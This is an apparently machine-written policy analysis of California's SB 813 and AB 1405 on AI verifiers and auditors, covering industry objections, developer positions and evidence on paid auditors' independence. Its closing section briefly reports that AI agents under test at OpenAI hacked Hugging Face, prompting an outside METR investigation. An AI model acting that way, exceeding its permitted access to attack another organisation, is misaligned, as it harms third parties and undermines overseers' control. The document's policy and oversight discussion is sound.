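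The law requires GovOps only to "consider" these matters, and it sets no threshold for expertise or independence. The 2025 bill had the same weakness. GovOps could fix it by writing strict criteria, such as a limit on the share of an IVO's income that may come from one developer.

The statute has one firm rule about money. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates," but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. For example, a chatbot developer could pay an IVO $200,000 for an assessment but could not promise another $50,000 for a favorable one. The rule does not forbid the developer from rewarding a lenient IVO with more work the next year.

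The criteria concern an applicant's abilities "with respect to an AI system or model in operation." Someone could read "in operation" as covering only products already in use, which would exclude tests before release, when a dangerous model is easiest to stop. A model running in a laboratory is also in operation in the ordinary sense, and GovOps would be wise to adopt that reading.

### Do IVOs have to be auditors?

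The signed law defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. Covered audits examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Under these definitions alone, a laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities but does not conduct such audits could not become an IVO.

Under Section 8898.4(a)(4), however, an IVO need not audit compliance with state law "in order to register with the agency." (The word "register" is probably left over from the August 24 text, which referred to registered IVOs.) In its letter of support, Anthropic also sharply distinguished audits, which assess internal controls, from IVOs, which can assess the models themselves and "check the homework" of developers.

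The specific exemption should prevail over the general definition, since the exemption would otherwise have no effect. The contradiction still matters because the organizations best able to test advanced models may have no interest in compliance audits. GovOps could resolve it with one sentence in its application requirements.

### Working groups and existing standards

GovOps has no instruction to write safety standards for AI systems, only to consider existing ones while it writes its criteria.

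GovOps also has to set up working groups and report their findings to the Legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors." The engineers know how the systems work, and including rivals makes it harder for one company to shape the criteria in its favor. But rival developers also share an interest in cheap and lenient verification. The law does not require the groups to include anyone from consumer, labor or civil rights organizations, which GovOps must consult only "as appropriate."

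GovOps also has to post its criteria online, review them regularly, and align them with existing auditing standards where practicable. SB 813 does not mention the Administrative Procedure Act, the state law that generally requires agencies to give notice and take public comments before adopting rules. The criteria for becoming an IVO probably count as rules, so GovOps may have to follow that process, which can take many months.

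### Suspending or terminating a designation

GovOps must write procedures for deciding whether to suspend an IVO or end its designation. The procedures must account for failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.

The table compares these with the five grounds for revocation in the 2025 bill, using the same nonprofit.

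| What happens | 2025 bill | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit skips its tests once, for its most dangerous client | Probably no ground, since the failure was not systematic | A failure to follow appropriate standards |
| It files a false annual report | No clear ground | A misrepresentation, if material |
| Its main donor was a chatbot developer from the start | No ground, since nothing changed | A conflict of interest |
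| A thief copies a client's model from its poorly protected computers | No clear ground | A lapse in cybersecurity |
| Its tests go out of date | An express ground | Perhaps a question of competence |
| A chatbot it approved kills a patient | An express ground, even if the nonprofit was not at fault | Relevant only if the nonprofit did something wrong |

The signed bill's list of grounds for ending an IVO's designation is better in most respects. It covers single failures as well as repeated ones, and it does not allow termination for an accident that no competent tester could have foreseen. GovOps can also suspend an IVO while the IVO fixes a problem, where previously the only penalty was losing the designation. The list should still have included outdated methods, since supporters so often argued that private verifiers would keep up with technology.

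The new law does not ensure that GovOps will find out about misconduct by an IVO. It gives GovOps no express power to inspect an IVO's files and does not require it to monitor IVOs between annual reports. It also sets no expiration date for designations. The 2025 bill and the January 2026 version would have required a verifier to reapply after three years, which would have forced a new review of its staff and methods. GovOps could probably set its own term in the application requirements.

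### Annual reports

An IVO's annual report to GovOps and the Legislature covers only the organization's standards and methods, any changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and any changes to the information in its application. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation.

Under the signed law, the nonprofit IVO must tell legislators how it tests chatbots, but it does not have to report its findings. The 2025 and January 2026 versions of the bill required verifiers to report the risks they had observed and the combined results of their assessments.

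Companies may find it easier to hire an IVO that doesn't have to report on them, even in aggregate. But an IVO could have reported aggregate results without exposing any company's secrets, and it could still do so voluntarily if its contracts allow it.

IVOs may also redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The redaction rule applies to documents that an IVO "provides," which seems to include the copy sent to GovOps. If so, GovOps, which supervises IVOs, may receive a redacted report, and SB 813 does not expressly entitle it to see the rest.

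### What the signed law leaves out

No one certifies AI products under the signed law. The nonprofit can test a chatbot and publish a favorable opinion if its client agrees, but that opinion has no official status, and GovOps must post a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. The law also does not stop an undesignated company from calling itself an independent verification organization, although ordinary false advertising rules would probably apply if it claimed state approval.

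Audits remain voluntary, and a company that hires an IVO has no statutory duty to open its files. The nonprofit will get whatever access it can negotiate. By contrast, the Illinois law gives auditors access to everything reasonably necessary for their work.

The statute's 2028 deadline applies only to GovOps's application requirements, criteria and procedures. Some news reports said that verifiers must be certified by then, but the statute sets no deadline for designating IVOs. It never expressly requires GovOps to designate one, although its definitions and reporting rules are written as if GovOps will.

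Earlier versions of the bill, by contrast, required the state to designate at least one verifier. GovOps can reject every weak applicant, but it could also finish its criteria on time and then leave good applications unanswered. A deadline for deciding each application, such as six months, would have prevented this without forcing GovOps to approve anyone.

SB 813 also provides no money for GovOps and no power to charge applicants a fee. The 2025 bill and the January 2026 version both allowed fees. If the Legislature does not fund the work, decisions may be slow.

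### AB 1405 and the registry of auditors

AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's companion measure, had also stalled. It passed the Assembly on June 2, 2025, but a Senate committee held it that August, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a page on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that GovOps estimated the July 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final text, on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page, is stricter than SB 813 in some ways.

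By January 1, 2029, GovOps must open an online registry of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without registering. The 2025 version applied only to audits required by state statute, of which there were almost none at the time. The signed version covers any audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, including voluntary audits.

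To register, an auditor has to provide:

- its name and business contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any certifications it holds
- a description of its services in no more than 500 words
- its standard procedures, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate

The statute does not require GovOps to judge whether what an auditor discloses is good enough. Registration therefore works more like a public listing than a professional license. An auditor with mediocre methods could register by describing them honestly, and clients would have to recognize the weaknesses themselves.

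The rules on conduct are stricter. Registered auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist, and keep their evidence for ten years. They cannot audit systems they helped build, or take an audit if a financial or personal tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Payment for the audit alone does not count as such a tie. An auditor cannot assign someone who worked for the client on the relevant systems in the past 12 months, and nobody assigned to the work may look for a job with the client during the audit. The 2025 version would also have barred auditors from working for a client for a year after an audit, but the signed law doesn't.

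Each audit ends with a signed report to the client, which must describe any deficiencies, suggest remedies where appropriate, and disclose gaps in the evidence or in the auditor's access. If a developer withholds test records from the auditor, the report should therefore include that fact. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so the client may be its only reader.

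Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct through GovOps's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do. This protection improves on the 2025 version of SB 813, whose whistleblower protections did not cover the certifier's own staff. GovOps can investigate an auditor, give it a chance to fix or contest the problem, and then remove it from the registry or refer it to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants must also register, but they can satisfy many of the rules by following their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

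AB 1405 has two drafting problems. First, its investigation and removal powers apply to registered auditors, and it sets no penalty for people who never register. The Attorney General might be able to sue them under California's general law against unfair business practices, but a specific fine would have been simpler. Second, read literally, the ban on unregistered auditing also covers a developer's employees when they audit its controls, because the definition of a covered audit is not limited to outside auditors. The Legislature almost certainly did not mean to stop companies from checking their own work, and GovOps could clarify this by regulation.

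### Registered auditors and IVOs

AB 1405 does not mention IVOs, and the signed version of SB 813 does not mention AB 1405. The two laws share a definition of a covered audit but define an "AI auditor" differently. AB 1405 defines it as anyone who assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party, while SB 813 defines it as someone who conducts a covered audit for a third party.

| | Registration under AB 1405 | Designation under SB 813 |
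|---|---|---|
| Main work | Auditing controls needed to comply with state law | Assessing the risks of AI systems |
| What GovOps decides | Very little, if the auditor supplies the required information | Whether the applicant has the expertise and independence |
| Needed to do the work? | Yes, from January 1, 2029 | No |
| Fee | Annual, limited to the reasonable cost of the program | None in the statute |
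| Public list | Required | Not required |
| Public reports of misconduct | Through GovOps's website | No provision |

Neither registering as an auditor nor becoming an IVO automatically gives an organization the other status. In 2029 the nonprofit could test a chatbot with thousands of questions about medicine doses without registering, because that would not be an audit of anyone's controls. If the pharmacy chain then asked the nonprofit to audit the chain's procedures for complying with California's chatbot laws, the nonprofit would have to register first.

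In the June version, IVOs were a higher grade of auditor. The signed laws come closer to treating auditors and IVOs as two occupations, though some organizations will do both. This division is sensible because someone who is good at checking records may be bad at testing a model for biological risks. It also means that customers may wrongly assume the state has tested an auditor's technical skill when they see the state registration number that AB 1405 requires in the auditor's advertisements.

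### The signing and the work so far

Richard Ramos reported on the day of the signing that the governor's office presented the two laws together as the nation's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI. That description is accurate for AB 1405, which sets standards of conduct for auditors, but it somewhat overstates SB 813, which contains few criteria and leaves GovOps to write the rest. Illinois had enacted its audit mandate two months earlier, but without auditing standards.

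As of early December 2026, GovOps does not appear to have published application requirements or designated any IVO. The main official step has been Newsom's September order, which set an earlier deadline of May 1, 2027. A later governor can withdraw that order, so Becerra's administration will decide whether GovOps has to meet the May date after he takes office in January. If he withdraws the order, the deadline in the statute still applies.

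Keeping the May date would leave a gap between the two laws. GovOps could start designating IVOs in mid-2027, while the registry need not open until January 2029. In the meantime, an IVO could sell compliance audits without following any of AB 1405's rules for registered auditors, and a client or employee who saw it cut corners would have no official form for reporting it.

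## The industry case against a California scheme

Technology trade associations opposed SB 813 in each of its AI versions, including the last, which requires nothing of their members. They mostly feared that California would endorse a profession that barely exists, using an approach that other states and international bodies might not adopt.

The associations were responding to different versions of the bill, though. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses quoted TechNet in January 2026, when the bill still provided for certification. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote again about the June 16 version, in which a state commission would write two tiers of safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted both letters in its analysis for the July 1 hearing. The Business Software Alliance wrote on August 25, the day after McNerney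 removed the commission and its standards, so its letter best shows what the industry still disliked about the bill Newsom signed.

| Objection | Who raised it, and about which version | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme lacks clear incentives and enough guardrails | TechNet, January 5 version | Largely unmet |
| Seven commissioners cannot know enough about every industry | Chamber of Commerce, June 16 version | Met: no commission |
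| The bill does not specify how the state would adopt safety standards or what force they would have | Chamber of Commerce, June 16 version | Mostly met: the state writes no safety standards |
| California's definition of a system that "substantially exceeds" compliance adds to a patchwork | TechNet, June 16 version | Partly met: no definition, but California still has its own designation |
| Designation is premature | Business Software Alliance, August 24 version | Unmet |
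| Verifiers need no minimum qualifications | Business Software Alliance, August 24 version | Unmet |
| "Identified" standards could count in lawsuits | Business Software Alliance, August 24 version | Unmet |

### Is it too early to designate verifiers?

The alliance pointed out that California has no general requirement for companies to have their AI audited. Legislators have not decided which uses of AI need an outside check, or what the check should cover. Auditing methods also vary with the type of system, the risk and the setting. If the state picks verifiers now, it may favor whichever methods the early applicants use.

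Suppose GovOps designates the medical chatbot nonprofit because of a test of 5,000 typed questions about doses. Other applicants would have good reason to copy that test, even if long conversations with worried patients would reveal more faults. In a separate statement, the Business Software Alliance said SB 813 and AB 1405 put "the cart before the horse."

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supported the June version, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It wrote that there were "no reliable standards for who is qualified" to test advanced AI, and that this gap would become harder to defend as AI became more capable.

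The Assembly committee's staff made a similar reply, citing the 2025 letter in which the Chamber, TechNet and two other groups complained about the lack of auditing standards. A year later, the Chamber and TechNet opposed a bill meant to supply some. They may want a professional or international body to set the standards instead of a state, so the two positions don't quite contradict each other. But they suggest that the Chamber and TechNet objected more to who would build the framework than to building one. The Business Software Alliance did not sign the letter, so its argument about timing needs a separate answer.

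Whether GovOps can check a verifier's test depends on what the test measures. Pharmacists already know the right answers to most questions about doses, so GovOps could have two of them check a sample of the nonprofit's test today. There is no comparable answer key for whether a model would resist human control. The alliance acknowledges that methods differ, but it wants the whole designation system to wait. GovOps could probably designate the nonprofit for medical chatbots while turning down applicants whose tests for other risks are still guesswork.

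Designation could also help testing methods mature, though the signed law is poorly designed for that. Judging a test requires comparing its results with what happens later, such as whether chatbots that passed go on to give dangerous advice. IVOs do not have to report their findings, so two of them could use different tests for years without outsiders learning which test caught more faults.

Verification methods are also developing without a state scheme. Anthropic has given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to what its own employees have.

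The alliance is right that early choices can be hard to reverse. In 1975 American securities regulators began recognizing certain credit rating agencies without publishing their criteria. New agencies struggled to gain recognition, and by the early 2000s mergers had left only three recognized agencies. SB 813 requires published criteria but sets no end date for designations. GovOps would not need to wait for the whole field to settle if it limited the first designations to particular kinds of testing and let them expire after two years.

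### Could an unqualified verifier get in?

The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney described SB 813 as creating requirements to ensure that IVOs have appropriate expertise and use credible methods. The Business Software Alliance read the text more accurately. GovOps must consider an applicant's expertise, but the statute does not require any of the following:

- a minimum level of experience in assessing AI
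- a record of successful work on similar assignments
- accreditation, which means that a separate body has checked the verifier's competence
- methods that someone else has validated

The alliance worried that customers, courts and the public would trust a state designation even if the organizations that held it varied widely in quality.

This objection is in some tension with the one about timing. In a young field, few applicants can have a long record or thoroughly validated tests. Strict minimums might leave California with nobody to designate, or only large accounting firms experienced in other kinds of audit. One such firm, EY, is a member of the alliance. The alliance could accept an empty list, since it argued that California should not create the designation unless it could ensure rigorous qualifications.

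GovOps can address much of this objection through its criteria, without another law. For example, it could give each applicant a chatbot with planted faults and count how many the applicant finds. GovOps could then judge organizations by the quality of their methods rather than by their age.

The alliance preferred requiring companies to run risk management programs and write impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. In an impact assessment, a company sets out whom a system might harm and how it will reduce the risk. The pharmacy chain would have to consider double doses before launching its chatbot. This proposal is tougher than SB 813 in that it would be mandatory. But the chain would be assessing its own chatbot, a weakness that SB 53's safety frameworks already have.

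### International standards

The Chamber argued that no group of seven commissioners could match established standards organizations, which bring together thousands of experts in specialized committees. Removing the commission answered the objection to its size, but the concern about expertise remains. Although GovOps no longer has to write safety standards for hospitals, banks and power plants, it still has to judge whether applicants can assess AI in those places.

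The Business Software Alliance also wanted California to build on international standards. It noted that a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had already published more than 20 for AI. SB 813 tells GovOps to align its criteria with existing auditing standards "to the extent practicable," and the alliance objected that this still lets California depart from those standards.

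ISO and the IEC already offer part of what California needs. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organization should manage its AI systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the competence of bodies that certify organizations to that standard. GovOps could accept accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 as good evidence that an applicant can examine a company's controls, but it would be much weaker evidence that the applicant can test a model for dangerous abilities.

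International committees are also slow. The Chamber praised a process in which experts develop standards "over many years," but developers may replace their models several times before the process ends. Hadfield and Clark's objection that voters cannot hold private standards bodies to account also applies to these committees.

Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization, supported the June version in a June 22 letter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a passage describing a system in which the state sets public-interest outcomes and independent experts check whether AI systems achieve them.

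The August amendments undid much of that division of labor. They met the Chamber's objection by removing the public body that was going to set the outcomes, which other supporters had praised. The Alliance for Secure AI had said that many AI proposals lacked a standing commission of this kind, and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight agency, had stressed the need for a central body to oversee AI policy. The signed law is therefore less open to the complaint that California is writing its own safety standards, but it also gives the public less say in what counts as safe.

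### Does a voluntary scheme add to the patchwork?

TechNet warned that developers working across state lines could face several technically incompatible sets of "best practices". It pointed to an IVO bill in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut. Virginia has enacted a measure on IVOs, according to the law firm Steptoe's legislative tracker (2026).

A patchwork of voluntary schemes is less serious than a patchwork of mandates, because a developer can ignore a scheme it dislikes. The passage from TechNet's letter also gives no example of two incompatible practices. Since August, the burden has fallen mainly on verifiers, which may have to apply separately in each state and describe the same tests on different forms.

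TechNet had a better argument about overlap within California. SB 813's commission would have written standards for auditors, and two chatbot bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, would have had the Attorney General write professional standards for auditors too. A chatbot company could have paid for two audits covering nearly the same questions. McNerney addressed this in July by amending SB 813 to require the commission to let companies reuse an audit from a substantially similar program. Removing the commission then reduced the overlap further.

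A national license would deal with the problem more completely. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have a federal center license IVOs and set their qualifications, and would require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year. The draft uses SB 813's term for verifiers, so state experiments and a national system need not conflict.

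In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) also expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state. (Carnegie's AI program has received money from Fathom.) Because that influence could spread good criteria or bad ones, the alliance's complaint about weak qualifications matters more than TechNet's complaint about numbers.

### Free-market groups

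The Reason Foundation, though wary of regulation, cautiously welcomed the 2025 version of SB 813 as a possible alternative to "heavy-handed regulation." It noted that companies were already attacking their own models to find weaknesses, but without clear standards or much coordination with public agencies. It thought private verifiers could develop shared benchmarks. Reason saw the immaturity of existing standards as part of the case for starting, whereas the Business Software Alliance later gave it as a reason to wait.

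Reason's commentary described the bill's legal protection as a reward for a "genuine, documented effort" to comply. The March text was more generous, requiring only a certificate. Some of Reason's approval may therefore have been for a stricter bill than the one McNerney had introduced.

Reason's main worry was that voluntary bodies might gradually become regulators. Its example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA grew out of voluntary associations, to which the federal government over time gave powers to make and enforce rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court held, in a preliminary and fairly narrow ruling, that FINRA could not expel a brokerage before the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency that oversees it, had a chance to review the decision.

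The comparison fits SB 813 only loosely. A brokerage that FINRA expels can hardly stay in business, whereas a developer that lost its certificate under the 2025 bill could have kept selling its product. Under the signed law, an IVO has no power over a company that does not hire it. Reason's warning will matter much more if California makes verification mandatory, as McNerney has proposed, because an unfavorable finding could then keep a product off the market.

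The January 2026 version was opposed by the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that describes itself as center-left. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists both as opponents but doesn't give their reasons. Neither was on the Assembly committee's list of opponents in July. They may have dropped their opposition when McNerney removed certification, or may not have registered a position on the new text.

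### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill

OpenAI is a member of the Business Software Alliance, but it broke with the alliance over SB 813. On September 9, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced the company's support for SB 813, AB 1405 and two other California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities, but he did not specify which bills these were.

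The alliance saw a state scheme as a source of divergence. OpenAI accepted part of its argument and would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, so that one set of rules governs assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. But Lehane argued that states should act until Congress does, which OpenAI saw as a way to get national rules sooner. If states adopt similar safeguards, Congress can later write them into national law, an approach he called "reverse federalism."

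OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the bill, which by then required nothing of the company. The Legislature had finished with it ten days earlier, and Newsom signed it the day OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI's different business may also explain its split with the alliance. Many of the alliance's members, such as Adobe, Salesforce and Workday, sell business software with AI inside it, and customers could start asking for an audit of each product. OpenAI has fewer products that customers might want audited and more to gain from public trust in advanced models.

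When OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53, some people suspected that safety was not its only motive, and Fortune (2026) reported one expert's view that this might be so. A large company can benefit from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. That suspicion is reasonable for mandatory rules, but it explains little about SB 813, which a small rival can ignore. Lehane also wanted national safety requirements to apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable models, and not to startups.

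Anthropic, which is not on the alliance's list of members, had endorsed both bills in August, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*, which credits Politico for the news. (The article wrongly describes the signed law as creating the commission.) Anthropic's support came before the final votes and followed a two-year change in the company's views.

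In 2024 Anthropic argued that outside testing should become central to governing advanced AI, and it expected the law to eventually require some form of testing. But it said that nobody yet knew what standards AI systems should meet, so it proposed building a prototype testing system and learning from the results. That proposal is a good reply to the claim that California had to wait for mature methods, though Anthropic was calling for experiments, not a state license.

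In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, even though the bill did not require outside testing. The company preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but said that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington," as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

By June 2026 the company wanted mandatory testing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared advanced AI models to airplanes, which have to pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a computing power threshold for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

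Amodei's stated reason was that the risks, once abstract, were now "clearly here." He did not claim that testing methods had matured, and the policy framework Anthropic released with his essay still asked governments to develop standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. The company had decided that waiting was more dangerous than relying on imperfect tests. In its letter, the Business Software Alliance compares immature audits now with better audits later, but does not consider what might happen in the meantime.

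Anthropic's framework is also much more demanding than SB 813. Evaluators would see unredacted risk reports, use the developer's most capable models, and publish their own view of whether the developer had assessed its risks properly. Developers could stop evaluators from revealing trade secrets but generally couldn't stop them from criticizing the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much outside evaluation a state should require. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Lehane wrote that OpenAI supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. Both accounts may be accurate, because a company can support audits of its procedures and still object to frequent outside assessments of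 how dangerous its models are.

Anthropic's framework also proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange a shared fund, so that evaluators would not depend on money from the developers they judge. SB 813 has no such fund and lets developers pay their evaluators.

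## Whether verifiers paid by developers can be independent

Under SB 813, verifiers depend for business on the companies they judge. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff objected in 2025 that this could lead to a race to the bottom. Certifiers that compete for business have a reason to lower their standards, since a developer will tend to hire whichever one seems most likely to approve its product.

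Supporters answer that the state decides who gets designated and can take the designation away. They add that approval from a verifier known for passing dangerous products would soon be worthless. But a reputation for leniency can also attract business, because the developer hires the verifier and may want a lenient one if it is in a hurry. A hospital choosing a chatbot wants a strict verifier, but strictness is good for business only if the hospital can see the verifier's findings and later learn whether they were right.

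### When honesty pays

An example with invented numbers shows how much the supporters' argument depends on detection. Suppose the medical chatbot nonprofit has ten clients of equal value and finds that one client's chatbot gives unsafe answers. If it reports the problem, there is a 50 percent chance that the client leaves, so honesty costs the nonprofit an expected 5 percent of its future income. If it hides the problem and the state finds out, it loses its designation and, we assume, all of its income. A verifier that cared only about money would then report the problem if the chance of getting caught were above 5 percent.

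More generally, honesty pays when

*chance of getting caught > chance that the client leaves × client's share of income*

If the nonprofit had only two clients, the chance of getting caught would need to be above 25 percent. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a verifier that specializes in them may depend heavily on one or two clients. Competition between verifiers also raises the threshold, because an unhappy client can more easily switch to another one.

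Losing a designation would probably not deprive a California verifier of all its income, because testing AI systems doesn't require one. If the verifier lost half its income, the required chances of detection would double, to 10 and 50 percent. Many people who test AI care about much more than money, so the calculation overstates their temptation. But it shows why the power to punish false reports does little to deter them if the state rarely discovers them.

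### Who chooses, who pays, who sees and who punishes

| | March 2025 bill | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier? | The developer, from the bodies the Attorney General designated | The company, which may also pick an undesignated body or nobody |
| Who pays? | No rule on fees; presumably the developer | The company may pay, at market rates that do not depend on the result |
| Who sees the result? | The state received combined results, and a developer could show its certificate in court | The company; the state has no right to the findings |
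| Who can punish a false result? | The Attorney General, mainly for systematic failures | GovOps, for a single failure or misrepresentation |

The 2025 bill made the conflict of interest worse by making the certificate more valuable. A developer honestly refused certification would have lost a defense against injury suits, so it would have had a strong reason to look for a more lenient certifier. Each certifier would also have audited its own independence. Under the signed law, a favorable report is worth less, so developers have less reason to look for a lenient certifier. That could change if California makes verification mandatory.

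The signed text requires "reasonable market rates", which should catch an inflated fee that is really a bribe. But a developer can hire a different verifier the next year, or give a friendly one profitable consulting work on another project. The law also doesn't mention free computing time or donations from a developer's employees, both of which matter in AI evaluation.

GovOps must consider whether an applicant ensures that "financial relationships do not impact the judgment" of the organization. That language could support a cap on income from any one developer, even though the law permits developers to pay verifiers.

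The law is weaker at detecting overly favorable audits, because nobody has to send GovOps the audit reports. The auditor's client is unlikely to complain about such a report, so GovOps would probably have to hear from an employee or from someone the chatbot had injured.

Other proposals handle this problem better by giving the government access to audit results, although the developer still picks the auditor. Illinois lets its attorney general see the audit reports on large frontier developers and makes the developers publish summaries, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis. The draft Great American AI Act would have a federal center receive and review the results of each audit.

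### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this question comes from pollution audits of factories in India. Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who sent the readings to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement and published the results in 2013.

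They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In the comparison group, plants went on hiring their own auditors. The 233 plants in the treatment group got a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' readings.
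- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

Auditors in the treatment group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked in both groups at once, and they reported more truthfully in the treatment group, where someone other than the plant paid them and might check their work. The improvement therefore did not come only from dishonest auditors dropping out.

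Plants in the treatment group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Better information seems to have reduced pollution because the regulator could act on it.

Gujarat's ordinary auditors were already subject to the kind of safeguards that SB 813's supporters rely on. The state licensed them, could disqualify them, and limited how many years in a row they could audit the same plant. These rules did not keep the audits honest when the plants chose and paid the auditors and nobody repeated the measurements, which is strong evidence against relying on designation alone.

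The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurement would achieve alone. If repeat measurement accounted for most of the effect, GovOps could get much of the benefit without changing who pays verifiers.

Second, smoke measurements are easy to check, because another technician can put a probe in the same chimney and should get roughly the same reading. Two verifiers could similarly test a model on a fixed set of questions about medicine doses and compare results. But they might disagree in good faith about whether a model would deceive its developers, so a regulator could not treat every disagreement as a sign of fraud.

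The trial also shows a weakness in SB 813's reference to market rates. Some ordinary audits in Gujarat seem to have cost less than actually taking the measurements would have. When clients want a clean report rather than an accurate one, the market rate may be too low to pay for a proper audit.

### Credit ratings and medical devices

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until the early 1970s, the investors who used the ratings paid for them. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase was concentrated in bonds where S&P had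 the most to gain from giving a high rating, such as those likely to bring in high fees.

The timing and the pattern across bonds both suggest that the fees were the cause, although this wasn't a randomized trial and something else could have changed at S&P in 1974.

The evidence on competition is less settled. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch, a third credit rating agency, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P became more generous and predicted defaults less well. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) found that differences between industries could explain this result. A race to the bottom is plausible, but there is a stronger case that payment affects judgment than that competition does.

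Rating agencies paid by the companies they rate can improve when they face a competitor paid by someone else. Han Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating the same companies. For AI, this suggests having a few verifiers paid by deployers, insurers or the public, even if developers pay most of the others.

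Credit ratings are mostly public, and investors eventually find out who defaulted, yet rating agencies still came to favor their clients. SB 813's assessments lack that openness and feedback, so the reputational pressure that some supporters expect to discipline California's verifiers would probably be weaker.

Europe's system for medical devices is closer to what SB 813 proposed in 2025. Governments designate private "notified bodies," and manufacturers choose one and pay it to assess their products. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. According to the facts before the European Court of Justice in *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to the company between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never examined its business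 records or ordered tests of the implants.

The manufacturer in that case was deceiving TÜV Rheinland, so the case doesn't show that fees corrupted it. But a verifier that depends on its client's cooperation is easy to deceive. A chatbot developer could give the nonprofit a version that behaves better than the one its customers use. European rules now require unannounced visits to device makers at least once every five years. SB 813 has no comparable requirement, although an IVO could ask for a contract clause allowing surprise tests.

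| Feature | Where it existed | In SB 813? |
|---|---|---|
| Official recognition that the state can withdraw | Gujarat, European devices | Yes |
| Assessed company chooses and pays | Gujarat's ordinary audits, credit ratings, European devices | Yes |
| Ban on payment that depends on the result | Gujarat trial, through fixed fees | Yes |
| Random assignment and central payment | Gujarat trial | No |
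| Repeat tests on a random sample | Gujarat trial | No, though GovOps could seek them |
| Findings go to the regulator | Gujarat | No |
| Findings are public | Most credit ratings | No |
| Unannounced inspections | European devices, after the implant scandal | No |

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

AI companies have been trying their own approaches to independent review in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI brought in outsiders to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail.

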